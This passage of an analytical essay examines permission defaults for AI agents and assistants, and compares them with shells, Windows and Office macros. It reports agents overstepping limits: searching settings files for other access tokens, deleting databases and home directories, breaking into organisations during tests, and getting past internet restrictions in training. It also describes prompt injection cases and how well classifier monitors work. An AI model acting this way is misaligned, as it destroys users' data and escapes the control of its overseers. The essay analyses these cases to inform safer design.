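Sharma and Grossman propose that each application describe its data as a tree. A calendar might divide into years, months and days, and a user could let an agent create events on 15 October 2026 without letting it change existing ones. Their system intercepts each request, determines which permissions it requires and blocks it if any are missing. The same approach could limit an agent to email from one sender in one month, which is close to the access Holly's request needs.

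Most of the extra work falls on the services, which have to describe their data and translate every operation into permissions. Some information also crosses the boundaries between permissions. An agent that can see only this week's events learns something about next week if one of them is marked "weekly". Holly would still have to choose the right permission, and she may not remember when the examiner wrote.

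Parkinson and colleagues focus on how long permissions last. In MCP's step-by-step process, an agent gains scopes as it works, but no step removes them. They propose that an agent start with a small baseline of authority and borrow more from a budget for a limited time. They suggest illustrative weights of 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. The agent can see these weights when it plans, so it has a reason to choose the weaker tool and return permissions early.

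The proposal also raises the cost as a session approaches a forbidden combination, such as untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to send data out or change something. It multiplies costs by 1/(1 − φ), where φ is the share of the combination that the session already has. With one of these three elements the multiplier is 1.5, with two it is 3, and the system refuses the third.

Holly's inbox contains both sensitive data and text from strangers, so an assistant that has read it would have two of the three elements. The system would then block it from sending email for the rest of the session, even after its permission to read had expired, because the messages could still be in its context. This would stop a prompt injection from sending her bank statements to a stranger, but it would also stop the assistant from replying to her examiner, an ordinary request after finding the email. Parkinson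 and colleagues present the idea as a research agenda and haven't tested how well it works.

### How a grant differs from a shell

The table compares a script that Holly starts from a shell with an assistant that has permission to read her Gmail.

| | Script from a shell | Assistant with a Gmail grant |
|---|---|---|
| What can it reach? | Everything her account on the computer can | All her email, but it can't send or delete any |
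| Who limits it? | Normally nobody | Google, on every request |
| How long does access last? | While the script runs, unless it arranges to start again | Until someone revokes it or it lapses |
| Where does it work? | On her computer | On any computer that has the token, unless the service restricts this |

The assistant is clearly safer than the script in how much it can reach. A stolen Gmail token can't open Holly's private key or delete her photographs. But the script stops when Holly closes her laptop, while the assistant's server can keep reading new messages for years. She also can't tell from her own computer that someone has copied the token.

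A newly installed assistant can't use Holly's email until she connects it, so the effective default is the list of scopes on the consent screen, which the developer chooses from those the service offers. After she agrees, the assistant can use everything on the list without asking Google or her again. It is as hard to find out how much access people have granted after some months as it was for OpenClaw, although services such as Google could count it. Each new connection adds to the total, and nothing prompts Holly to remove an old one.

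Some assistants ask for approval before they send or delete anything, even when their OAuth scopes already permit these actions. The approval prompt can catch a model's mistake, but it runs in the assistant's software. The people who stole tokens from Drift and Context.ai never used that software, so a prompt there could not have stopped them.

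## How far the comparison with shells and macros holds

Here are the answers to the three questions for the older programs and the agents. The first two describe what a new user gets.

| Program | What could it do? | What may it do without asking? | What do users allow after some months? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script from a Unix shell | Anything the user's account can | The same | Nothing left to allow in that account |
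| Program on a typical Windows XP home computer | Almost anything on the computer | The same | Nothing left to allow |
| Ordinary program since Windows Vista | Anything a standard user can | The same | Administrator rights, in about 90% of consumers' early prompts |
| Word macro in 1995 | Anything the user's account can | The same | Nothing left to allow |
| Office macro from the internet since 2022 | Nothing until the user unblocks the file, then anything the account can | Nothing | Unknown |
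| Claude Code, November 2026 | Anything the user's account can | Edit most project files and run commands that a classifier accepts | In June, under the old default, about half of users had a shell allow rule and a quarter of sessions started in bypass mode |
| Codex, June 2026, in a version-controlled project | Change the project and read most other files, without network access | The same | Unknown |
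| Pi, July 2026 | Anything the user's account can | The same | Nothing left to allow in that account |
| OpenClaw, October 2026 | Anything the account running it can, and send messages through connected chat services | Almost all of that | Unknown |
| Windows agent workspace, June 2026 | Nothing until an administrator turns it on, then use shared folders and, with consent, six of the user's own | Use what all users share | Unknown |
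| Assistant with an OAuth grant | Everything in the scopes the user accepted | The same | Unknown, though old grants usually remain |

Pi and OpenClaw start with the authority of a shell and few checks on it. Claude Code has the same authority, subject to approval, and Codex has much less. Agents therefore have no common default yet, so the comparison with shells and macros is partly a prediction about how their defaults will change. Whether it proves right depends heavily on what users allow over time, which is unknown for most agents.

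### Why agents might repeat the pattern

The argument that agents will end up with full user authority by default has four premises:

1. A general-purpose tool is more useful with more authority.
2. Users feel the cost of limits at once, while harm is rare and often falls on other people.
3. Users and vendors therefore loosen the limits.
4. The loosened limits become the default.

### Does usefulness require authority?

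People who let agents work without approval prompts report large gains. Willison (2025), in *Living dangerously with Claude*, writes that bypass mode "feels like a completely different product" because Claude Code's default mode at the time needed constant attention. He asked the agent to get a text-recognition model running on a small NVIDIA computer that is awkward to set up. The agent took 40 minutes and needed three more prompts, and he had breakfast while it worked. McQuaid (2026), another developer, also finds agents far more productive at some tasks in this mode.

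Neither Willison nor McQuaid recommends giving an agent full access to a personal account. Willison's agent worked in a new container on a separate machine. McQuaid calls a good sandbox essential, and his favourite tool runs agents in a separate macOS user account. Both benefited from an agent that didn't stop to ask permission, but an agent can work that way without being able to read all their data. Tests by Zhu and colleagues support this, since network isolation hardly hindered agents on purely local work.

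The premise is stronger for assistants such as OpenClaw. An assistant can't tidy Holly's inbox without access to it, or find duplicate photographs across her laptop without reading most of her files. Some coding work, such as repairing a live server, also needs real authority.

### Who pays for limits and who pays for harm

The economic premise draws on *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (Herley, 2009). Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argues that ignoring security advice is usually rational. Following the advice takes every user effort, often every day, but it helps only the few who would otherwise have become victims. If each victim suffers harm H, and the advice lowers a user's yearly chance of becoming one by Δp, then it is worth Δp × H a year to the average user. If the effort of following it is worth more than this, the advice does more harm than good.

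Herley's example is phishing, in which criminals use fake websites to steal passwords. He estimates that it caught 0.37% of users a year and assumes that each victim spent 10 hours sorting out the damage, which averages 2.2 minutes a year across all users. Even if checking web addresses for one minute a day prevented all phishing, it would take each user 365 minutes a year, 164 times as long as the time it saved. Banks also covered almost all of the stolen money, so users had little to lose except time.

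The same calculation works for approval prompts. Suppose Holly gets 60 prompts each working day and spends five seconds reading each one, which adds up to five minutes a day, or 20 hours over 240 working days. Suppose also that the main danger is the agent destroying work that would take her 400 hours to redo. Reading the prompts is then worthwhile only if it lowers the yearly chance of this by more than five percentage points. Nobody has published the actual reduction, but Holly could reasonably guess that it's smaller than that.

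The claim that harm falls on other people fits some cases better than others. Melissa overloaded the mail systems of whole organisations, and the Drift thieves took information about people who had never seen a consent screen. Hegelich and colleagues cite a report from late 2026 about a defence contractor who connected a personal coding agent with administrator credentials to a Pentagon network. Over two months, the agent sent passwords and a map of the network to an outside website. If an agent deletes Holly's thesis, however, she bears the loss herself, so she has more reason to be careful than Herley's bank customers, whose banks would refund their losses.

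A stronger objection is that Herley's argument concerns effort, and some limits take little. Codex's sandbox requires no effort from Holly until a task needs something outside it. Herley thinks people would accept protection that gave them more benefit for their effort. His argument is therefore a good reason to expect people to abandon constant prompts, but a much weaker one to expect them to abandon confinement.

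### Do users and vendors loosen limits?

Users often loosen the limits on their agents. In *How I use AI agents to write code*, Lawson (2025) describes "automation blindness", in which he skims each command and types "yes". This scared him, so he began running Claude Code in bypass mode inside a container. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, a survey by Wang, Li and Tian, uses the term "scope creep" for permissions that only grow. Each click on "always allow" widens what the agent may do, and the survey found that only two of 21 products offered any way to narrow it again. Vendors loosen limits too. Microsoft cut the number of prompts in Windows 7, and OpenClaw's developers restored its command tools within weeks of removing them from new installations.

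But people who tire of a limit don't always abandon it. Lawson dropped the prompts and added a container, which arguably made him safer. Microsoft refused to let Windows 7 users exempt their favourite programs from User Account Control. Wang and colleagues also cite browser warnings about website certificates, which most people ignored in the 2000s. People heeded them more often after researchers simplified the wording, reduced the number of warnings and made the safe choice automatic.

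### Do loosened limits become defaults?

The older cases offer little evidence that programs that start with limits will lose them. Shells and early Word macros had full user authority from the start, and Windows and Office later moved towards tighter defaults, though not steadily. These histories do show that full authority can last for decades once it is the default.

OpenClaw fits the premise best because it stopped asking for approval by default in April 2026. Claude Code fits it only partly, because a classifier replaced most human approval and users still have to choose bypass mode. Codex has kept its sandbox, at least up to June.

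Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, gives a reason to expect limits to erode anyway. His Embrace The Red essay, *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, borrows its title phrase from the sociologist Diane Vaughan. The phrase describes how an organisation comes to accept departures from its own safety rules. Before the Challenger space shuttle disaster, people explained away evidence that cold weather caused damage because earlier flights had succeeded.

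Rehberger thinks the same thing is happening with agents. A team takes a temporary shortcut, nothing goes wrong, and the shortcut becomes normal practice. Competition makes this more likely because it rewards speed. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), Rehberger writes that organisations confuse "the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security". He especially criticises vendors that make insecure choices for their users by default. Willison shares the worry and asks whether anyone will care before prompt injection causes serious economic harm.

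Auto mode provides some evidence for Rehberger's view. When it launched in March 2026, Anthropic recommended using it in isolated environments. Five months later it became the default for new sessions on ordinary computers. But by then Anthropic had compared it with human reviewers and paid outsiders to attack it, which is better than relying on a lack of accidents.

Macros also fit Rehberger's argument poorly. Macro viruses became the most common kind of virus within about a year, so nobody could have thought the default was safe. Microsoft kept macros easy to enable for decades despite frequent and obvious harm. Customers depended on macros, which probably explains the delay in restricting them better than false confidence does.

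### Agents can do harm without an attacker

Apart from bugs, a macro does what its author intended, so Holly can safely run one from an honest and competent supervisor. An agent can exceed an honest request even when nobody is attacking it. Anthropic lists four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action: it may be overeager, misjudge what an action will affect, follow a prompt injection, or pursue a goal of its own. Anthropic said in March that it wasn't seeing agents pursue goals of their own in practice.

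Its examples of overeager behaviour would be hard to anticipate from the user's request. One agent hit a login error and began searching settings files for other access tokens. In another case, described in Anthropic's August announcement, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead, but auto mode blocked the attempt.

OpenAI's models have made similar mistakes. In mid-2026 Willison quoted a statement about a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files. The deletions happened most often in Codex's full access mode, without the sandbox or automatic review. In these cases the model tried to point the variable for the user's home directory to a temporary folder, then made what the statement calls an honest mistake.

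Microsoft's 2022 macro block is a limited model for agent vendors because it depends on where a file came from. Even if Holly gets her agent from a trusted company and uses it only on files she wrote herself, it could still delete them. Checking the source of the program or the text can reduce attacks, but preventing accidents requires limiting what the agent can do or checking each action.

Accidents may also make harm more common than the economic argument assumes. An attacker has to find a victim, but an agent could make a mistake on any task, so accidents should increase as people use agents more, unless models improve fast enough to compensate. People who lose their own files to an agent may want tighter limits, even though most macro users never wanted them.

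### A model can compare an action with the request

Word 97 showed the same warning for every macro because it had no information about what the user wanted. The classifier in auto mode has that information, so it can block a command that doesn't fit the request.

The best argument for review by a classifier is that many people hardly review anything. Anthropic's experiment with planted commands suggests that a classifier is very likely an improvement for someone who approves every prompt without reading it, but not clearly for someone who reads them carefully.

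Willison rejects using AI to detect prompt injection as a security defence because it doesn't work every time. This is a strong objection for attacks, since attackers can keep trying until an attack gets through. It matters less for accidents, because an overeager agent isn't searching for a gap in the classifier, and catching most mistakes is better than catching none.

Wang and colleagues raise two further problems. An attacker may be able to manipulate the reviewing model as well as the agent, and a short request such as "fix this bug" may not contain enough information for any model to know what the user would allow. Anthropic filters the classifier's input, which reduces the danger of manipulation but doesn't help when the user hasn't said what they would allow.

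Reviewing models also vary widely in quality. Hegelich and colleagues tested a small model on 120 attacks and 120 harmless coding actions. It blocked every attack but also 98.3% of the harmless actions, which would make an agent useless. Anthropic's own classifier raised very few false alarms, but BestHub reports a miss rate of 81% across 128 scenarios in the first independent test of auto mode. Hegelich and colleagues were promoting a rival design, and the independent test used deliberately ambiguous requests and an early version of auto mode. Still, Holly can infer very little about how safe she is from knowing that a model reviews an agent's actions.

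### Has anyone put risk-based screening into a product?

Wang and colleagues examined 59 papers, 21 agent systems and 26 security add-ons as of April 2026. Fifteen of the 21 systems could ask users to approve actions during a task. They conclude that every remedy for approval fatigue in these products has one of two weaknesses. Choosing "always allow" or granting permission for a whole session widens what the agent may do without review. Automatic approval inside a sandbox avoids this but works only if the sandbox is configured correctly.

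In July 2025 an agent from Replit, an online coding platform, deleted a production database. Wang and colleagues trace the deletion to settings that let the agent change live data during development work.

The survey favors a third approach, in which low-risk actions run automatically and the agent interrupts the user only for risky ones. In controlled experiments, a research system called RTBAS used this approach and stopped all targeted attacks, while the agent lost only 2% of its usefulness. According to Wang and colleagues, no production system had adopted risk-based screening.

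That claim was doubtful even in April. The survey's own appendix lists Cursor among the systems that estimate risk and ask only when it exceeds a threshold, and describes Codex as approximating this by asking only when an action would leave the sandbox. Claude Code's auto mode and Codex's reviewer had also appeared by the end of that month.

Later products contradict the claim. OpenClaw's optional auto mode fits the survey's description almost exactly. Claude Code's version differs a little because the agent usually tries something else before it involves the user. Several companies were using it daily by the summer. At Gusto, for instance, about 10% of sessions since mid-May included a refusal, according to Vorwerck.

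The products may not work as well as RTBAS did in the laboratory. In the prompt injection tests that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, 19.03% of attacks succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex's full access mode, compared with 5.83% with Codex's reviewer. The reduction is large, but the remaining risk is serious for anyone whose agent reads a lot of hostile text. Anthropic competes with OpenAI, and OpenAI had released a new version of the reviewer by the time the results came out.

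The survey's two categories no longer cover every remedy. Like an allow rule, automatic review lets an agent do more without a person's approval, but the reviewer examines each new command separately instead of accepting every command that matches a rule. Claude Code's auto mode also suspends the broadest allow rules, which reverses some of the scope creep that Wang and colleagues describe.

### An agent can work on a machine that nobody needs

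Office macros normally ran on the computer where someone opened the document, alongside that person's other files. A coding agent needs only a copy of the project, so it can work on a remote machine that its operator deletes afterwards. Willison thinks the best sandboxes run on someone else's computer, and he recommends services such as Codex Cloud and Claude Code for the web. An agent there can have full authority over its account without having any over the user's laptop.

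On such a machine, bypass mode is a reasonable choice if the only concern is deletion, because Holly still has the original if the agent erases everything. Theft is harder to prevent. Willison says that controlling which files an agent can reach is easy, but controlling its network connections is much harder. He warns about the "lethal trifecta" of private data, text from strangers and a way to send data out. A remote machine that holds private code and has an open network connection can have all three. For this reason, Lawson uses bypass mode in his container only for side projects whose code he wouldn't mind someone stealing.

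Disposable machines also suit some tasks much better than others. Holly could send a copy of her thesis to one for formatting. She couldn't use one to organise the photographs on her laptop without uploading them, or to clear her inbox without connecting her email. So the comparison with shells is weaker for coding agents than for personal assistants, which often have to change the things their owners care about.

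### Vendors can change an agent's default within weeks

A poor default for agents need not last nearly as long as the one for macros did. Microsoft's block on macros took almost a year to reach some companies, while Anthropic began making auto mode the default a week after announcing the change. Office customers had spent years building documents that relied on macros, whereas few people have built much that depends on an agent's starting permissions.

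Vendors can loosen a default just as quickly, as OpenClaw's developers did. Vendors also have less control over existing users, such as those who had already set Claude Code to start in bypass mode and left it that way.

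## Which forces that reversed earlier defaults could act on agents

Few users asked for the tighter defaults that Windows and Office got, and many complained about them. The changes came from public incidents, vendors with control of a platform, employers, government rules, easier ways to confine programs, and pressure on developers to write programs that need less authority. All six could affect agents too, but so far they have done more to change who reviews an agent's actions than to reduce what the agent can access.

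### Public incidents

Macro viruses appeared before Word's first built-in warning, and ransomware was one of Microsoft's stated reasons for the 2022 macro block. Incidents like these turn a possible harm into an actual one that customers complain about, but they can take decades to change a default, as they did with macros.

The best-known agent incidents of 2026 happened in AI laboratories' own tests and training. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, by the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research (2026), reports that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests, as Chia and Cress (2026) reported in the BBC's *Anthropic's Claude AI escapes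 tests to hack three organisations*. In September, an OpenAI agent got past limits on its internet access during a training run, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

These agents worked in set-ups that no ordinary user has. The incidents are good reason to distrust an untested sandbox, but they are little evidence of what people like Holly let an agent do on a laptop. OpenAI responded by pausing training, which also concerned its own work.

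No vendor appears to have changed its users' permission defaults because of these incidents. Anthropic announced auto mode as Claude Code's new default eight days after it disclosed the three break-ins, but it gave other reasons. It argued that users were approving prompts out of habit and that the agent got more done when it didn't have to wait for approval.

Accidents in ordinary use are more directly relevant to these defaults. In one, the developer Sebastien Guillemot asked Claude for a script to clean up temporary files left by his agents. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* describes how the agent tested whether the script would refuse to delete his home directory. The script correctly identified the directory as dangerous to delete, but the test's cleanup step reused the variable holding the directory's path and deleted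 the directory. Guillemot recovered most of his data from other records.

In another case, an agent deleted about 48,000 working files in under two minutes because it followed folder links out of a test copy. The account in TechRadar's *'I broke something'* relies on a Reddit post that has since disappeared. Most replies blamed the developer for not keeping a remote backup. If people blame users for lost files, vendors have less reason to change anything.

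An attack on many people at once would be harder to dismiss this way. The Japanese trade publication @IT describes a small precedent in *「11回止めたのに本番DBが消えた」*. Attackers put malicious code into Nx, a tool for managing large software projects, and the code instructed AI agents already on victims' machines to search for access tokens and private keys. Like Melissa, the code used authority that software on the machine already had.

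Vendors may be responding to accidents with narrower fixes. By November, Anthropic listed a rule that blocks a recursive deletion if the target is a variable whose value the classifier can't see. The rule covers a case similar to Guillemot's accident, although Anthropic doesn't link the two, and it wouldn't necessarily catch a deletion inside a script. It also leaves the agent's authority unchanged. There would be better evidence that incidents were pushing vendors to restrict defaults if a vendor cited one as its reason for giving new users' agents less access, then kept the restriction when customers complained.

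### Vendors and platform owners

Microsoft could start all Windows programs with reduced rights because it controlled the operating system they ran on. Developers who wanted to reach Windows users had to adapt. No single company has comparable control over agents.

| Who sets the limit | What it can restrict | What it can't restrict |
|---|---|---|
| Maker of the operating system | Any agent running on the computer | An agent on a remote server that uses the owner's online accounts |
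| Developer of the agent | Its own product | A rival product, even one that uses the same model |
| Online service | What each token permits on that service | Files on the user's computer |

An agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for rental businesses. According to Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously*, the agent was running in Cursor with an Anthropic model. Anthropic's defaults for Claude Code therefore had no effect on it.

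An agent vendor has a great deal of control within its own product. Anthropic can turn auto mode off from its servers, and sessions that would have used it then start in Manual mode. Microsoft, by contrast, could not have withdrawn Enable Content from every copy of Office within hours.

Competition seems to reward vendors for interrupting users less. Buyers notice permission prompts in the first hour but may never notice that an agent could have read a private key. Anthropic promotes auto mode with the example of Nuro, whose research agents run overnight and have finished work ready for review by morning. Similarly, OpenClaw's developers removed command tools from new installations but soon restored them.

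Competition doesn't always loosen limits. Codex avoids many approval prompts by confining commands, so a vendor can offer fewer interruptions and less authority together. Safety can also help sell a product. In its announcement, Anthropic compares Claude Code favourably with Codex on resistance to prompt injection. But it doesn't compare how much of the computer a command can reach once it runs, where Codex has the stricter default, and customers can't reward a stricter limit they haven't been told about.

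Operating system makers have so far let others decide whether to limit agents' access. Microsoft's agent workspace is optional, and agents that run in a terminal don't have to use it. If Windows or macOS started every agent with limited access, including those whose developers hadn't prepared for it, that would repeat what Vista did with applications.

### Organisations

From 2016, companies could block macros from the internet with a policy that employees couldn't override, six years before Microsoft changed the default. Such policies avoid the problem Herley identified, in which each user weighs a daily nuisance against a rare harm. An administrator makes the decision once and doesn't see the prompts.

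Anthropic's *Managed settings* describes a similar mechanism for Claude Code. Suppose Holly's university installs a policy file on staff laptops. The file can turn off bypass mode, stop Claude Code from reading certain files, and make it ignore any permission rules Holly has saved. Her own settings can't override it. Administrators can also turn off auto mode. Codex has its own policy file, `requirements.toml`, and the security company PromptArmor offers *Claude managed-settings.json · Codex requirements.toml*, a tool for writing both files.

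These policies have gaps that an administrator could easily miss:

- A company can send a policy from Anthropic's administration website as well as install one on each laptop. By default, Claude Code applies the policy from the website and ignores most of the one on the laptop. It shows no warning, though a status command lists the sources it skipped.
- Cowork, Anthropic's assistant for general office work, runs on Claude Code but never fetches the policy from the website. An administrator has to install a policy on the device as well.
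- If the company makes Cowork run in a full virtual machine, the policy on the device doesn't reach it either. A company that improves confinement in this way can lose some of its control over permissions.

Managed settings also apply only to Claude Code. If the university lets Holly install software, she can install Pi and run it without these restrictions.

Organisations sometimes use their control to loosen permissions. Garner Health, a health technology company, used managed settings to make auto mode the default for all 550 employees, according to Anthropic. Auto mode replaced lists of permitted commands that staff had maintained by hand. The change may have been an improvement for employees who approved everything, but it let the agent do more without a person's approval.

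Other deployments still require approval by default. Claude Code starts in Manual mode for organisations with the HIPAA health-privacy configuration, although employees can switch to auto or bypass mode unless an administrator has disabled those modes. Anthropic also offers these organisations a stricter template with a sandbox and a list of permitted network destinations.

*Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes a service through which scientists use coding agents on shared research computers. Each scientist gets a separate container, and users control the approval of actions that change something, such as submitting a job. The agent runs under the scientist's own identity, so the facility can attribute every job to a person and the agent can't exceed that person's privileges. That limit on privileges protects other users, but Unix has always placed the same limit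 on a shell. The scientist's laptop is safer because the agent works elsewhere. The evaluation consists of case studies, which show that the system works but not how carefully people read its approval requests.

Nobody has published the share of companies that ban bypass mode. If managed settings are making a difference, the share of Claude Code sessions that start in bypass mode should fall much faster at companies that use these settings than among people who manage their own computers.

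### Law, liability and insurance

Advice on permissions can become an obligation, as it did in Australia. The country's Cyber Security Centre advised organisations not to let individual users make decisions about macros. Since 2022, the federal government has required its departments to follow the Essential Eight, a list of security measures that includes macro restrictions, so a department that leaves macros open must now justify this to people outside its own security staff.

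Several laws could affect agents, but the main ones don't specify which actions an agent may take without asking.

| Rule | Status | Connection with agent permissions |
|---|---|---|
| EU General Data Protection Regulation | Binding | By default, organisations may process only the personal data they need for each purpose |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 | Makers of defective software can owe compensation for destroyed data |
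| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Main duties due in December 2027 | Software sold in the EU needs a secure default configuration |
| EU AI Act, rules for high-risk systems | First duties due in December 2027 | People must be able to oversee systems used for purposes such as recruitment |
| California's SB 53 | Binding since January 2026 | Large AI developers must publish safety plans and report serious incidents |
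| NIST's work on agent identity | Voluntary | Explores how to identify agents and authorise their actions |

The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the postponed dates for the AI Act's high-risk duties. Even when those duties apply, they won't cover most coding agents and personal assistants, because editing a thesis or a program isn't a high-risk use. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is like California's law and regulates the companies that develop the largest models rather than their users' settings.

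The Cyber Resilience Act is more promising because it concerns defaults directly. A regulator could argue that an agent isn't secure by default if any command it runs can open every file in the account. The vendor could reply that a classifier reviews those commands. The Act doesn't settle which would be right, and its main obligations don't apply for another year.

Liability could influence vendors without prescribing a setting. Under the new Product Liability Directive, a person can claim for destroyed or corrupted data unless they use it for professional purposes. If a defective agent deletes Holly's family photographs, she may have a claim against its maker, but PocketOS couldn't use the directive to recover the value of its customer database. Holly would still have to show that the agent was defective, which would be easier if it had ignored a restriction than if she had accepted a warning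 and turned on bypass mode.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) set out its work on agents in a February 2026 concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. Private companies don't have to follow it. Large customers can make such guidance effectively compulsory by writing it into their contracts, but a concept paper is an early step.

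Insurers have begun to treat AI as a separate risk. Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to use standard wording from Verisk, an insurance data company, to exclude harm from generative AI from general liability policies. A company without cover has a reason to limit its agents, since it would bear the losses itself. But a blanket exclusion applies whether the customer runs agents in a sandbox or in bypass mode. By contrast, many cyber insurers made multi-factor login a condition of cover after the ransomware losses of the early 2020s. No insurer appears to have published prices that depend on an agent's permission mode.

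Legal pressure would be evident if a vendor cited a legal duty for shipping a tighter default in Europe than elsewhere, or if insurers began asking applicants whether they had disabled bypass mode.

### Cheaper confinement

Vista kept many old programs working with reduced rights by redirecting their writes to private copies of system folders. Confinement is much easier for users to accept when they don't have to give anything up or configure it themselves.

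Confining an agent has become easier too. Vendors rent out remote machines that start with only a copy of the project, and Codex sets up its own sandbox. Restricting an agent's network access is harder. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, network isolation barely affected local work but blocked many tasks that needed a connection.

By November 2026, Claude Code's optional sandbox had a way to reduce that cost. As Anthropic describes it, a sandboxed command in auto mode works as follows:

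1. The command starts without network access.
2. If it needs a connection, the agent lists the required hosts along with the command.
3. The classifier reviews the command and the list together.
4. If the classifier approves, the sandbox opens those hosts for that command only.

Suppose Holly's thesis converter needs a font from one website. If she has turned on the sandbox, the converter can download the font, but hidden code in it can't send her private key to an unlisted server. For a shell, someone would have had to describe what each command needs, but an agent can write the description itself. A prompt injection might cause the agent to list an attacker's server, and Holly would then depend on the classifier to detect it.

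Researchers hope to derive all of an agent's permissions from its task in a similar way. A request to format a thesis might give the agent permission to read one file and write another, without Holly choosing anything. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviews 21 proposals for letting users control agents' permissions. Five use context, such as the user's request, to predict what to allow. Another, MiniScope, uses an optimisation program to find the smallest set of privileges the task needs.

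Permissions can also be based on a user's earlier choices. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) surveyed 205 people about hypothetical situations and used the answers to design a model that predicts what each person would allow. The design is preliminary, and a choice that suited one task may not suit the next.

If a prediction is too broad, the agent keeps unnecessary authority, and if it's too narrow, the user has to approve an extension mid-task, which brings back the prompts. Parkinson and colleagues mention a system called Progent that narrows an agent's permissions automatically but widens them only with approval.

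Michael and Roesner looked for three qualities in the 21 proposals. Twelve took little effort from the user, eleven defined permissions in a mathematically precise form, and twelve enforced them without depending on a language model's judgement. No proposal had all three, though Michael and Roesner think the combination is achievable. The existing proposals therefore don't yet give vendors a complete design to adopt.

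They also tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026: the Claude and ChatGPT chatbots, ChatGPT's agent mode, Claude Cowork and Codex. Most either asked for approval often or let a model decide in ways the user could barely see. With one tool set to "Needs approval", Claude created an email draft without asking and later said it had inferred permission from the request. ChatGPT's agent mode used Gmail freely through a remote browser, although the ordinary chatbot had to ask before using it. Working on a remote machine therefore protected the user's computer but not the email account.

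Because the products are closed, Michael and Roesner could only observe how they behaved, and the details may have changed since. Their findings still suggest that a setting's name poorly predicts what an agent will do.

Another low-effort approach is to let users write a few rules in advance. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who didn't work in software. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of these, and the other 7 were overreach, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget.

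The first group approved or refused each action. In the second group, a model let eight actions run and referred the other ten to the user. In the third, people first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information.

| | Approve every action | Model refers some actions | User's own rules |
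|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds, including writing the rules |

After adjusting for differences between people and actions, Yan found that the rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than requiring approval for every action. The 14.5-point gap between the rules and the model's review was not statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

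The rules did little because people mostly chose not to decide in advance. They picked "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the overreach that the agent asked about. Their reluctance made sense because the rules' four broad categories couldn't separate spending that was part of the task from spending that wasn't. "Never spend money" would have prevented the agent from booking the airport ride, which was part of the task, while "always allow" would also have let it buy a lounge pass.

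It is less clear why these people approved more overreach than the others when asked. Those most opposed to an action may have chosen "never", which removed them from the approval figures. That can't explain the whole difference, because the totals in the table include the actions that "never" blocked. Perhaps writing rules made people feel that the remaining requests were safer.

Some of the approvals may not have been mistakes. Yan counted a call to the airport to confirm a flight as overreach because nobody had requested it, but at least 84% of those asked in each group approved it. Participants also had no real money or messages at risk. The experiment gives a reason for caution about asking users to write general rules, but it is weaker evidence about limits that software derives from each task.

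In the second group, the model referred all seven overreach actions to the user, and people then approved nearly half of them. Blocking everything it referred would have stopped all the overreach, but also three of the eleven required actions. Claude Code's auto mode usually blocks what its classifier rejects, which avoids relying on a tired user but makes such false alarms more disruptive.

If easier confinement were changing defaults, a widely used agent would set an enforced limit on its authority for each task without the user configuring anything, and most users would still have that limit on after several months.

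### Pressure on developers to need less authority

User Account Control led many developers to write programs that didn't need administrator rights, because each unnecessary request for those rights produced a prompt that annoyed their customers. Agents get much of their excess authority from the services they use, and the makers of those services rarely face comparable pressure to limit it.

Techzine reports, for example, that PocketOS's agent was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a problem with credentials. It tried to fix this with a token it found for Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. The token was meant for a limited function but had broad permissions. With one request, the agent deleted a storage volume that held both the production database and its backups. Railway didn't ask for confirmation, and the most recent remaining backup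 was months old.

A token restricted to the staging environment would have prevented the deletion, whatever the model decided. Railway was in the best position to offer one, but PocketOS and its customers suffered most of the immediate harm. The incident may have damaged Railway's reputation, but reputational damage is a weaker and slower pressure than a prompt on every customer's screen.

Finer permissions also require work from each service. In the system proposed by Sharma and Grossman, a calendar company would have to describe its data, state what permissions each operation needs, and supply a function that identifies which part of a request the user hasn't yet permitted. The system depends on that function being correct, so a mistake in it could let an agent do something the user hasn't permitted. The company would pay for this work, but the benefit would go mainly to customers who use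 agents. The investment may become worthwhile as more customers use them.

A few mechanisms already push in this direction. In its review, Google requires developers of public applications to justify access to Gmail, although an approved assistant can still read the whole mailbox. Developers can mark a Claude Code tool as requiring the user's participation, and Anthropic says the agent then prompts the user even if an allow rule matches. A cloud company could mark its deletion tool this way. The mark would not have helped PocketOS, however, because it applies only when an agent uses the tool, and an agent with a powerful token can contact the service directly.

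Agents themselves could push developers toward tools that need less authority. If the untested budget that Parkinson and colleagues propose led agents to choose such tools, developers of broader tools might lose business. This would resemble the pressure from User Account Control, except that the agent would encounter the inconvenience instead of the customer. But under the proposal, the owner would also consider raising the baseline when an agent keeps making legitimate requests for more authority, so permissions could broaden as well as narrow.

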